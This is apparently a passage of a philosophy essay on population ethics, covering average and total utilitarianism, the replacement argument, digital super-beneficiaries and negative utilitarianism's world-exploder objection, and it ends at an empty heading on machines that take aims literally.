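The same three people live in both outcomes. In the second, the middle one is born later and all three are worse off by 1, yet Grill's view ranks it higher. Tarsney and colleagues call this objection decisive, and it is hard to see how to answer it while holding that well-being matters because of the people who have it. The plain average view and the total view both avoid this result.

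On Grill's view, killing someone can still make the world better, because a person's well-being counts for less the more people were born in the same year. Taking 30 units of well-being from someone in a group of a hundred lowers the value of the world by 0.3, and giving 1 unit to someone in a group of two raises it by 0.5, so a killing that did both would count as an improvement. Grill doesn't discuss such a case, but he finds this weighting implausible for people who already exist. He thinks averaging is appropriate only for future lives that are worth living, and that the well-being of people now alive has to count in some other way. If he is right, we can't use his view to judge whether it would be good for anyone now alive to die.

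Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, nonetheless defends the average view against what he describes as a near consensus that it is absurd. He points out that seemingly every theory of population ethics has implications that are hard to accept, so having some is not enough to refute it. Grill's own reason for defending averages is that we hope the people born in 2100 will live well, and don't particularly hope that there will be a lot of them. Many people do seem to think about the future this way. That is a reason to care about how well future people live, but far from a reason to welcome the death of anyone whose life is merely good.

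### Deaths that improve the figures

Few people would defend the momentary version once they saw what it implies about killing, but it is the version that public statistics most resemble. Income per head, for example, is a country's income in one year divided by the number of people living there that year. If three people earn $30,000, $20,000 and $4,000, the average is $18,000. If the poorest dies, total income falls from $54,000 to $50,000, but income per head rises to $25,000.

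Poverty measures behave in the same way. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, call it a "glaring paradox" that when poverty kills a poor person, all the commonly used measures show less poverty. If 20 out of 100 people are poor and five of them die, the poverty rate falls from 20 per cent to about 15.8 per cent. Kanbur and Mukherjee propose new measures designed to avoid this.

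Economists' models can have the same flaw. According to Tarsney and colleagues, economists who study growth and climate change often add up the average well-being or consumption of each period, but don't always specify whether they mean a generation's lifetime average or the average among people alive at the time. If they mean the latter, a climate policy could score better just because it let poorer people die early.

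Expelling people below the average also raises a national average, even one calculated over whole lives, if it covers only residents. Tarsney and colleagues recall a joke by the American humorist Will Rogers that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. The same can happen with incomes. If one country has two people on $30,000 and $20,000 and another has one person on $10,000, moving the person on $20,000 raises the first country's average from $25,000 to $30,000 and the second's from $10,000 to $15,000, although nobody earns more.

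Income per head is still a reasonable guide to how well off people are when the population changes slowly and for ordinary reasons. It is a bad guide to whether removing people has made things better, because the people who lost most are no longer in the figures. Life expectancy, by contrast, would fall, because it is calculated from the same year's death rates, which the killing would raise. The $11,000 a head that Lianos uses to work out an ideal population is also an income per head, so it describes how the people in a smaller population might live but leaves out anyone who died to make it smaller.

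## The total view and the replacement of everyone

A happy person adds to the total even if they are less happy than others, so the total view, unlike the average view, gives no reason to remove them merely for being worse off. In the earlier example of three people at 10, 8 and 3, the death of the person at 3 lowers the total from 21 to 18, so on this view it makes the world worse. But the total view can give a reason to remove someone when doing so makes room for somebody else.

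### How the total view counts a death

If a woman dies at 40 instead of living to 80 with one unit of well-being a year, the total view counts her death as a loss of 40 units, leaving aside the effects on other people. Chappell explains in *Value Receptacles* that if a death is bad only because fewer good experiences follow it, then killing someone is no worse than failing to create a person who would have had the same experiences. On the total view, the birth of someone who will have 40 units therefore makes up for the woman's death, and if the new person will have 41, the total is higher than if she had lived and no one had been born.

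The total view favours replacing the woman only where places are limited and the new person could not have lived if she had stayed alive, for instance on an island that can feed no more people than it already does. If there is room for both, keeping her and adding the newcomer gives 81 units, which is better than 41.

On the lifetime version of the average view, replacing people with equally happy people is a loss, while on the total view it makes no difference. Suppose one person occupies a place on the island for 80 years, or two people occupy it for 40 years each, always at one unit a year. The total is 80 either way, but the average over lives is 80 in the first case and 40 in the second.

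### Singer's replaceable animals

The idea of replacement became well known through Peter Singer's work on animals. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, traces it to the first edition of Singer's *Practical Ethics* (1979). Singer claimed that it can be permissible to painlessly kill an animal that is not self-aware, provided one also creates another animal whose life will contain at least as much good as the first had left. A farmer who kills a contented hen and hatches another in its place might meet this condition. By 1985, Singer had accepted that whatever holds for such animals must also hold for human beings at a similar mental level, including newborn infants, and this made him notorious.

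Singer wanted to avoid extending replaceability to persons, meaning self-conscious beings. He once suggested applying the total view only to beings without self-consciousness, and counting self-conscious beings only if they will exist whatever we choose. He dropped the suggestion in the second edition, as *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) records. He later appealed to preferences instead. A hen has no desire to go on living, but a person usually does, and Singer held that the birth of someone new is not enough to make up for frustrating that desire.

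The legal philosopher Herbert Hart questioned this in his review of the first edition. He asked why a replacement's new preferences can't outweigh the desire to live if other people's preferences can. Singer replied that a new preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. This is why nobody makes himself thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this "debit view", a newcomer's satisfied desires add nothing to offset the frustrated desire of the person who died.

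McMahan argues convincingly that the debit view fails. If satisfying a desire only cancels a debt, the best possible life has a value of zero, and any frustrated desire makes a life's value negative. No life would be worth living, and having children would be wrong. Singer avoids this by counting happiness as a separate good, so that a child's future happiness can outweigh the desires the child will inevitably fail to satisfy. But then enough happiness in new lives can also outweigh an existing person's desire to go on living, though this may take several new lives. Singer could say that no amount of happiness ever outweighs a frustrated desire, but that would again make having children wrong.

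McMahan believes that persons are not replaceable, but defends this belief on other grounds. His dilemma seems to apply to any theory that adds the good in new lives to the good in existing ones. If such a theory counts more kinds of good, or gives more weight to the desire to live, more new people are needed to justify a killing, but the killing could still be justified.

### Replacing the whole population

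Jamieson's *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* (1984) extends the argument from one person to everyone. In a passage quoted in Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), Jamieson describes the replacement argument, which is meant to show that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everybody now alive if they are replaced by equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. He reports that many philosophers had rejected the total view partly for this reason. According to Knutsson, academic writers have barely mentioned the argument since, although they often discuss smaller cases, such as replacing animals or infants.

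Knutsson revives it with two cases. In "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all human beings, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, which would make the sum of future well-being slightly greater. "Suboptimal Paradise" is the same except that the Earth has already become a paradise without suffering. If the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being, killing everyone is right in both cases. The paradise case rules out the excuse that the victims had poor lives anyway.

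On the total view, even a small improvement can justify replacing everyone if it lasts long enough. Suppose eight billion people each have one unit of well-being a year. Someone kills them all painlessly, the Earth stands empty for a year, and then eight billion new people appear who are 1 per cent happier. The empty year loses 8 billion units, and the extra 0.08 billion units in each later year make up for that loss after 100 years (8 ÷ 0.08).

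| Years after the empty year | Total if nobody is killed (billions) | Total after replacement (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 80.8 | −7.2 |
| 100 | 808 | 808 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8,008 | 8,080 | **+72** |
| 10,000 | 80,008 | 80,800 | **+792** |

The time needed to make up the loss is always the loss divided by the yearly gain. If the killing were painful, and the pain were as bad as losing ten years of everyone's well-being, the loss would rise to 88 billion units and take 1,100 years to make up. If the killing were painless, as in the original version, but the new people were only 0.1 per cent happier, it would take 1,000 years. The loss happens only once, so a yearly gain that continues for long enough will exceed it, however large it is. Anyone who counts all future years equally and expects a very long future can therefore justify almost any harm in the present by a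 tiny permanent improvement.

By the same arithmetic, replacing everyone would lower the expected total over a long future if there were more than about a 1 per cent chance that the replacements never appeared. Knutsson makes a similar point about replacing people with the help of a very capable artificial intelligence. He finds it plausible that a careful and peaceful approach would be best on the total view, because a failed attempt could prevent a vast amount of well-being.

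Gradual replacement can produce a higher total than killing even if killing carries no risk of failure. In the invented example, people could live out their lives while the happier kind gradually took their places over 80 years. Compared with having the new population from the start, this loses the 1 per cent gain for an average of 40 years, or 3.2 billion units. Killing everyone loses the new population's entire first year, or 8.08 billion units. Gradual replacement is therefore better by almost 5 billion units, even before counting fear or pain. But if the new people were more than about 2.6 per cent happier, waiting for them would lose more than an empty year would, and killing would produce the higher total. The total view therefore provides no objection in principle to killing everyone, though it often favours something gentler.

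The new world may even contain more suffering than the old one. Suppose a person now has 10 units of joy and 2 of suffering a year, and a replacement would have 20 of joy and 11 of suffering. The net total rises from 8 to 9, although the suffering is more than five times as great. Knutsson observes that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, and he doesn't think creating more happiness is enough to justify it. He uses such replacement cases to argue that the total view is at least as vulnerable to arguments about killing everyone as negative utilitarianism, which holds that our only duty is to minimise suffering.

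### The Repugnant Conclusion

The "repugnant conclusion", which Lianos used against the total view, is a separate objection. In the numerical example below, a life at level 1 is barely worth living.

| | People | Well-being per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| World Z | 1.1 trillion | 1 | **1.1 trillion** |

On the total view, Z is better. Even if everyone in A were twice as happy, a population of more than two trillion at level 1 would have a larger total. Many people find this so hard to believe that they take it as a reason to reject the total view, whatever else the view could explain.

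Tännsjö (2002), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, defends the conclusion and lists others who have accepted it, including Richard Sikora, Yew-Kwang Ng, Robin Attfield, Jesper Ryberg and Alastair Norcross. He thinks "repugnant" is a misnomer, and that we go wrong if we ask which of the two worlds we would like to live in. That question is misleading because it can lead us to compare one life in A with one life in Z, which leaves out the trillion or so people who exist only in Z.

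Greaves replies that on a realistic curve, the total peaks long before lives get that bad. Her reply concerns what she calls the practical version, in which the population of poor lives has to be possible with the resources we actually have. The total view still implies the theoretical version, which is about imaginable populations, but she thinks the practical one would be harder to accept.

The earlier example of a fixed stock of 20 billion units illustrates her point. The best population there was ten billion people with a well-being of 0.5 each, for a total of 5 billion. If the same world held 19.8 billion people, each would get about 1.01 units and have a life barely worth living, at about 0.01, for a total of only 0.2 billion. Almost all the resources would go on keeping people just above zero, leaving very little to make their lives good.

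The Repugnant Conclusion is a ranking of worlds and does not imply that anyone should be killed. In ranking Z above A, it favours the world with 110 times as many people. A person can accept that Z is better and still think it wrong to force the inhabitants of A to give up their good lives to bring it about. A moral bar on killing blocks the replacement argument but does not affect the Repugnant Conclusion, because the comparison does not require anyone to die.

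### People as containers

Critics of utilitarianism often explain what is wrong with replacement using an image from Singer, in which people are containers of something valuable and breaking one doesn't matter so long as its contents are poured into another without spilling. They object that, under utilitarianism, happiness is what matters and people matter only as containers for it.

Chappell argues that a utilitarian needn't think this way, and can instead hold that happiness is good because it is good for the person who has it. If someone with this view became convinced that a certain pain was good for Bob, they would stop wanting to relieve it for its own sake. Someone who cared only about the amount of pain in the world would still want to remove it, whether or not this helped Bob.

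Chappell also distinguishes weighing people against each other from treating them as interchangeable. In his paper, a character named Connie has enough antidote to save only one of two poison victims. Because the total will be the same whichever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that this is a moral mistake. He thinks she should be torn, because each victim's welfare is a separate good and the death of either is regrettable for that person's sake. A utilitarian can have a separate desire for each person's welfare instead of a single desire for the largest total, and would then still make trade-offs but regret them.

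*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) quotes Seth Lazar's objection that the position Chappell rejects is a straw man. Lazar sees no way to value total well-being for its own sake and each person's well-being only as a means, because the total is nothing more than everyone's well-being taken together. Chappell's original paper contains an answer to this. He is indifferent between equally pleasant massages of his left and right feet, because he cares about each pleasure only as a contribution to his pleasure as a whole. It seems possible to make the mistake of caring about people in the same way, so the position isn't a straw man, even if few utilitarians would admit to holding it.

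Chappell's distinction answers the charge that utilitarians must think of people as containers. But it doesn't protect those people any further, because separate desires of equal strength lead to the same choices as a single desire for the total. A utilitarian who killed eight billion people and mourned each of them would have a better attitude than one who felt nothing, but would still have killed them. Chappell acknowledges that his argument leaves open whether utilitarianism is right about what we should do.

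Another of Chappell's suggestions does affect the ranking. Death cuts off people's plans, and a utilitarian can count that as bad in itself, on top of the happiness that the victim misses. Chappell thinks this could outweigh the gain from replacing somebody with a marginally happier substitute, and for one person it probably could. In the example with eight billion people, if the thwarted plans counted for another 50 units each, the initial loss would rise from 8 billion to 408 billion, and the change would take 5,100 years to make up for it instead of 100. If the future lasts a million years, replacing everyone would still come out ahead.

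The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and gave existing things a special claim. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) describes his view that something valuable in itself deserves to be cherished, which means preferring to keep it even when something more valuable could replace it. Applied to people, this fits how parents feel about a child. They wouldn't swap their daughter for a happier one, and we would think badly of them if they did. But Cohen's preference holds only "within limits", so his view might also allow the exchange if the gain were large enough. Participants in a workshop with Cohen apparently pressed him on another question, why it should matter so much that something already exists.

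### Accepting the result

Some utilitarians would instead welcome replacement. In a 2016 article in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, which Knutsson quotes in his own translation, Tännsjö writes that it is good for each of us to die and give way to people who see the world with fresh eyes. He asks why humanity shouldn't do the same for beings who are wiser, more peaceful and happier than we are. He expects genetically improved people first and artificial intelligences later, and imagines a night sky in which each point of light is "a blissful robot".

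Knutsson knows of no passage where Tännsjö recommends killing everyone for this purpose, and thinks Tännsjö may have a gradual, peaceful change in mind. Such a change is close to what happens anyway, since we all die and others follow. Someone can like the idea that the next generation will be better than ours without thinking that anyone is permitted to hasten the change.

Tännsjö accepts some killing for a better outcome. Knutsson (2017) reports, in an appendix included only in the online version of his paper, that Tännsjö thinks a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient whose organs would save five others, if there were no bad side effects. Tännsjö replies to those who find this monstrous that we evolved a reluctance to kill at close quarters and by force, and that force has no moral importance in itself. This may explain some of our reaction to the doctor, but it explains little of our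 reaction to Suboptimal Earth, where the killing would seem no better if the killer did it by pressing a button on another continent.

Another objection to trusting the reaction is that nobody can imagine billions of lives, or the happiness of beings far superior to us. Knutsson answers that the numbers needn't be large or the happiness unusual. It still seems plainly wrong to kill the hundred people in a village and replace them with a hundred slightly happier strangers.

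Utilitarians can also reply that a decent person would never be disposed to do such a thing, but Knutsson notes that on their view the act itself would still be right whenever it had the best outcome.

### Replacement by artificial minds

The replacement argument requires a source of happier people, and for a long time nobody could name one. Several philosophers now think artificial minds could be that source. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures that have much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

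Shiller starts with the widely held belief that we shouldn't make life much worse for future generations for a small gain to ourselves, for example by heating the climate for profit. This belief holds even if our choice determines which people will exist. He then argues that no good distinction separates it from a duty to benefit future generations greatly when we would give up little to do so. If artificial creatures would have far better lives than human children, having them as our successors is a great benefit to the future. The argument does not rely on the total view, but it does assume that such creatures could be conscious, and that their designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and the other faults that evolution gave us.

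Shiller explicitly excludes force and suicide. Humanity could end by each generation having fewer children than the last, and he would not forbid anyone to have children. His premises support this restriction, since the duty applies only when it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, and being killed is not a small sacrifice. The total view has no such restriction. An act-consequentialist who accepted it would have to compare a slow extinction with a fast one in the way described above, and the better artificial lives would be than ours, the more value would be lost with each year of waiting.

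Shiller considers the objection that a world without human beings would be less varied. He replies that designers could produce more variety than nature has, and that a small number of people could remain if variety required it. He treats our attachment to our own species as a bias like those in favour of one's own race or sex. That seems too quick, because someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that other minds matter less, just as a person can want her language to survive without looking down on other languages. Shiller does allow that a sceptic who rejects his conclusion could take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

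Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would follow if there were already "super-beneficiaries", beings that get much more well-being than humans do from the same resources. A digital mind might be one because it needs few resources to run, lives through years of experience in a short time, or enjoys pleasures more intense than any of ours. They write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, we ought to give such beings all our resources and "let humanity perish" once we were no longer useful. People would die from losing their food and land, even if nobody killed them directly.

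*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary, notes that the original paper conflates two claims: that a single digital mind could benefit more from resources than a person does, and that digital minds could outweigh us because there would be so many of them. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, which counts only the sum of benefits, but it matters to anyone who thinks that a large benefit to one individual has a stronger claim than tiny benefits to a crowd.

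The possibility of minds that need few resources also weakens Greaves's reply to the Repugnant Conclusion. Her curve describes human beings, who need a good deal of food and space before their lives are worth living. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the resources needed to build a mind rise faster than its capacity for well-being, the largest total would come from vast numbers of tiny minds, so something like world Z could arise even with limited resources. If capacity rises faster, the largest total would come from a few giant minds. Nobody knows which is true, but both outcomes would leave little room for humans.

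Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend letting humanity perish. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, since digital minds could make the world so rich that even 0.01 per cent would be a fortune. They think the harder problem is designing institutions that would still protect the human share once people were a small and slow minority.

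A strict maximiser would not be content with 99.99 per cent. If the future could contain a billion times as much well-being as the present world, the missing 0.01 per cent would equal the well-being of a hundred thousand worlds like ours. Shulman and Bostrom support the compromise for reasons other than maximising well-being: we may be mistaken about what is valuable, people who disagree have to live together, and each side does better by agreeing in advance to share than by risking the loss of everything.

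## Aims of ending suffering or conflict

The total view can justify killing everyone if happier beings replace them, but some other aims can justify it even without replacements. If the aim is to minimise the total amount of something that only living beings can undergo or do, such as suffering or war, that amount is smallest when nobody is left. The optimum population is then zero, whatever resources and technology people have.

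A small change in the aim can remove this result. In an invented village of ten people, eight each suffer 1 unit a year, and two have a painful disease and each suffer 6 units. Treatment would reduce each patient's suffering to 1 unit.

| | Total suffering | Suffering per person | People free of severe suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| The two patients are cured | 10 | **1** | **10** |
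| The two patients die | 8 | **1** | 8 |
| Everyone dies | **0** | no value | 0 |

If the aim is to minimise total suffering, killing the patients is better than curing them, because a cured patient still has the ordinary troubles of life. Suffering per person is the same whether the patients are cured or killed, and it is undefined for an empty village because that would mean dividing by zero. The last column shows a good that requires people, so the cure ranks first and the empty village ranks last. An aim of this kind can still favour killing one person to spare two others, but nobody can achieve it by killing everyone.

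### Smart's world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism tells us only to minimise total suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper came close to it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he proposed that we demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Tabatabaei (2026) explains in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* that Popper was partly arguing against utopian politics, in which the promise of happiness can be used to justify authoritarian rule.

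R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the case of a "benevolent world-exploder", a ruler whose weapon could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive would certainly suffer somewhat before they died naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism makes it the ruler's duty to use it. Smart thought we would rightly call using it wicked.

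The same reasoning applies to single murders. Even a painful murder would usually benefit the victim, because the toothache and illness ahead of him outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". Grief and public disorder count against killing, but Smart suggests that a state could control the disorder by issuing licences.

Popper's other two principles were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. Smart answers that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and there is no long run after the weapon goes off. According to Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper conceded that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the test of right action, but said he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes this reading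 because Popper called his principles the most important ones of humanitarian ethics. Both sides agree that he was not a negative utilitarian.

Ingemar Hedenius published the objection in Swedish three years before Smart did, and he aimed it at his own theory. According to Knutsson (2016), that theory values happiness and things other than well-being, but holds that some evils are so bad that no amount of good seems able to outweigh them. The objection can therefore be a problem for people who care about much more than suffering.

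Defenders of negative utilitarianism have often replied that the plan wouldn't work. David Pearce argues that nobody could prepare the extinction of all sentient life without causing great distress. Clark Wolf argues that a policy of secretly killing the most miserable people would frighten everyone else once they heard of it. Both are probably right about any real attempt, but the weapon R. N. Smart imagined kills painlessly and without warning. Harry Acton and John Watkins objected that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, compared their objection to denying that zero is a number.

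A more serious practical difficulty is that the weapon might increase animal suffering. Knutsson notes that if only human beings died, there would be room for more wild animals to live and suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. The weapon is therefore sure to reduce suffering only if we don't count animals. A negative utilitarian ruler might have to leave it unused, but the reason would be its effect on animals rather than the deaths of the people it would kill.

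Tabatabaei thinks such replies miss the real danger, which is that people who care only about reducing suffering may slide towards eliminating those who suffer. His examples range from giving up a food that causes discomfort to the mass deaths at Jonestown and Heaven's Gate. The mild examples are weak evidence, because someone who gives up a food survives and benefits. The cults are better evidence that a wish to escape suffering can lead to deaths, although social justice and spiritual purity also motivated their members. Tabatabaei wants negative utilitarians to add a right to life, which would make suffering one concern among several.

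### Milder versions of the view

Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the destruction would cause little suffering compared with everyday life. He distinguishes four versions of the view, each of which would favour a painless end to the world in different circumstances.

| Version | How it weighs happiness and suffering | When a painless end would be better |
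|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | The future would contain any suffering |
| Lexical | Both count, but no happiness outweighs any suffering | The future would contain any suffering |
| Lexical threshold | No happiness outweighs suffering beyond a certain amount | The future would contain that much suffering, or its happiness would not outweigh the lesser suffering |
| Weak | Suffering counts more, at some exchange rate | Suffering, at that rate, would exceed happiness |

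Ord objects to the lexical version by imagining a perfect world where someone pricks a thumb on a rose but finds that the scent more than makes up for it. Under the lexical view, we should still give up everything good about that world to prevent the prick. A threshold avoids this, but Ord thinks it creates a strange gap. He considers a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each is only finitely worse than the next, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness should outweigh it.

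Knutsson answers that the boundary could be vague, just as no single hair separates the bald from everyone else. He also suggests that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all happiness together can never be worth more than 1 million units, it can't outweigh suffering that counts for 2 million, even without a large gap in badness between any two similar pains. This works, but near the ceiling another billion happy lives would add almost no value.

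Ord's main objection applies to the weak version too. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts three times as much, the exchange is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it makes the world worse even though everyone is better off. Knutsson replies that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym, either involve no real suffering or prevent more of it later. That may well be true of the gym, but it doesn't answer cases where people accept real suffering only for the sake of happiness.

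### Whether the total view does better

Many people who reject negative utilitarianism because of the elimination argument prefer the total view. Knutsson thinks this is a mistake, because the total view is no safer. Besides facing the replacement argument, it implies that if the sum of future well-being is going to be negative, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, even if no one replaced them.

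J. J. C. Smart thought that only a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy, could expect total well-being to be negative. Knutsson replies that much less is needed, and he is right, because a minority with terrible lives could outweigh a contented majority. He also thinks that animals, who are the great majority of sentient beings, mostly fare badly. He cites ratings of American farm animals' welfare, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields.

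| | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |
| Dairy cattle | 4 | 0 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Caged laying hens | −8 | −7 |
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |

The United States produced nearly nine billion meat chickens in 2007, so whether its farm animals' total welfare is positive or negative may depend on which expert is right about these chickens. If Shields is right, the obvious remedy is to close the farms. Wild animals are a harder case, because a cod can produce a million young or more, nearly all of which soon die. On the total view, whether the world should continue could depend on whether those brief lives are slightly worse than nothing and whether there will be enough future happiness to make up for them.

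Knutsson also denies that real circumstances are more likely to make killing everyone the best option for a negative utilitarian. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and pathogens capable of killing everyone would be extremely hard to use. Artificial intelligence seems more capable of causing extinction, but it might then spread through space and create far more sentient beings, which a negative utilitarian would fear.

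The best answer to Knutsson is that negative utilitarianism supports killing everyone in some cases where the total view doesn't. Suppose everyone is very happy and wants to go on living, no better population is available, and one person will someday prick a thumb. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be better to kill them all, and the total view doesn't. Knutsson replies that it is unclear how to count the cases in which each theory favours killing, and that only the total view favours killing everyone when this would increase both suffering and net well-being. He is right that there is no obvious way to count the cases, but the thumb-prick case is a strong objection without any counting, because everyone would lose everything they value to prevent a pain that one person would hardly notice.

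A supporter of the total view can at least say that the inhabitants would lose something good. Knutsson denies this because he thinks positive well-being doesn't exist. When he examines his own experiences, even of major accomplishments, he finds relief but nothing above neutral. *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* similarly counts every state without suffering as ideal, including dreamless sleep and non-existence. Other people report experiences above neutral, and Knutsson accepts that the disagreement may be about how each person labels experiences. That is a weak basis for claiming that billions of people who are glad to be alive would lose nothing by dying.

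Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants part of Knutsson's case. He writes in a 2022 draft that objections to negative utilitarianism have "little force" in deciding between it and classical utilitarianism if they have counterparts against the classical theory. He therefore looks for new objections, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, which quotes the draft, argues that these have counterparts as well.

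Knutsson seems right that replacing negative utilitarianism with the total view wouldn't make anyone safe from elimination, since neither theory has a rule against killing. But this doesn't make negative utilitarianism acceptable, because a person can reject both. As Center for Reducing Suffering points out, someone who gives priority to suffering doesn't have to accept either theory, because they can also hold other values that forbid destroying the world.

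### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that the threshold view is harder to avoid than it looks. He doesn't endorse it, but derives it from two claims that many people find plausible:

- Some number of lives spent in torture is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Enough lives that are only just not worth living can outweigh any group of happy lives.

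He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that unaffected people make no difference to it.

The first step shows that a single tortured life is already worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life is at least as good as k slightly bad lives. Then two are at least as good as 2k, three are at least as good as 3k, and so on for any number, which contradicts the first claim. For the second step, take any group of happy lives and find the number n of slightly bad lives that outweighs it. Since one tortured life is worse than those n lives, the options rank as follows, from best to worst:

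1. adding nobody
2. adding the happy group and n slightly bad lives
3. adding the happy group and one tortured life

However large and happy the group is, it can't make up for one tortured life.

Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations helps very little. The argument then requires some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate that 10²⁸ people can be expected to live in the future. The expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of having such a life were less than one in a billion billion.

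Rejecting the first claim usually means accepting that ten billion lives of agony are better than a vast number of lives that are almost worth living. The total view implies this, and Blackorby and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they couldn't see why this implication is repugnant. Rejecting the second claim means holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. On that view, if the brief lives of countless fish are only slightly bad, they could never outweigh the best human lives. The second claim looks easier to give up, because it sounds right when we picture obvious misery, but the argument requires it to hold even for lives that are almost worth living.

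Some readers find support for the threshold view in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with the citizens who leave because it is wrong to treat the child that way. He does not react the same way when he imagines a child in a distant country whose suffering does not benefit the city, but whose rescue would destroy the city.

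Even someone who accepts the threshold view needn't want the world to end. Mogensen notes that the threshold might be so extreme that nobody will ever live a life that reaches it, and that a ranking of populations doesn't tell us what to do. His argument is also about adding lives, so if it shows that there should be no more people, those alive now could stop having children. It gives no reason to kill anyone already alive.

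### Peace in an empty country

The idea of ending a conflict by getting rid of people is much older than negative utilitarianism. In *Agricola*, written around AD 98, the Roman historian Tacitus has the Caledonian leader Calgacus accuse the Romans of making a desert and calling it peace. Immanuel Kant opens *Perpetual Peace* (1795) with a Dutch innkeeper's sign that bore the words "perpetual peace" and a picture of a graveyard. He later warns that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only in the graveyard of the human race. He therefore wants to ban methods of war, such as assassination, that make it impossible for enemies to trust each other afterwards.

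Johan Galtung's *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969) distinguishes negative peace, the absence of direct violence, from positive peace, in which social arrangements don't cause avoidable harm either. If someone dies of tuberculosis when medicine could have saved them, Galtung counts that as violence even though nobody attacked them. A country with no people has negative peace and no unjust social arrangements, so it lacks positive peace only if positive peace requires more than the absence of such arrangements. Galtung also describes positive peace as social justice, with a fair distribution of power and resources, which requires people to share them.

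Even someone who only wants to reduce violence has to count the killing done to reduce it. If wars killed 100,000 people a year, killing today's 8.2 billion people to prevent them would cause as many deaths as 82,000 years of war. Extermination seems to bring peace mainly when one counts wars instead of victims, or leaves out the extermination itself.

Most people who want a smaller population for the sake of peace believe that fewer people, or a different mix of people, would fight less. They don't want an empty world. James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), found that more populous countries were more likely to have civil wars, but their estimate implies that doubling a country's population raises the odds of a new war by only about a fifth. If the same relation held for a country that lost half its people, more than four-fifths of the risk would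 remain, and there would be more wars per head.

The evidence on age is stronger. Henrik Urdal's *A Clash of Generations?* (2006) used data from 1950 to 2000 to study "youth bulges", measured by the share of 15- to 24-year-olds among everyone aged 15 or over. Where that share exceeded 35 per cent, the risk of armed conflict within the country was 150 per cent higher than in countries with an age structure like that of most developed ones. A common explanation is that young men without good jobs have less to lose by joining a rebellion. If, for example, a country with few young adults had a 2 per cent chance of a new conflict each year, a country with many would have a 5 per cent chance, and would still avoid a new conflict in 95 years out of 100.

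In *Youth Bulge and Civil War* (2016), Omer Yair and Dan Miodownik separated ethnic civil wars from others and found that the share of young adults helped to explain only the non-ethnic ones. A youth bulge is therefore a poor explanation for ethnic wars, which are the conflicts people most often have in mind when they want to change a country's ethnic make-up.

Neither study supports killing as a way to lower the risk. Killing people at random, as Thanos does, leaves the share of young adults unchanged. Killing the young in particular would itself be a violent conflict, and survivors may replace the dead. Cambodia had a baby boom after the Khmer Rouge fell in 1979, which gave it a very young population two decades later. Smaller families gradually lower the share of young adults without killing anyone.

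### Machines that take the aim literally

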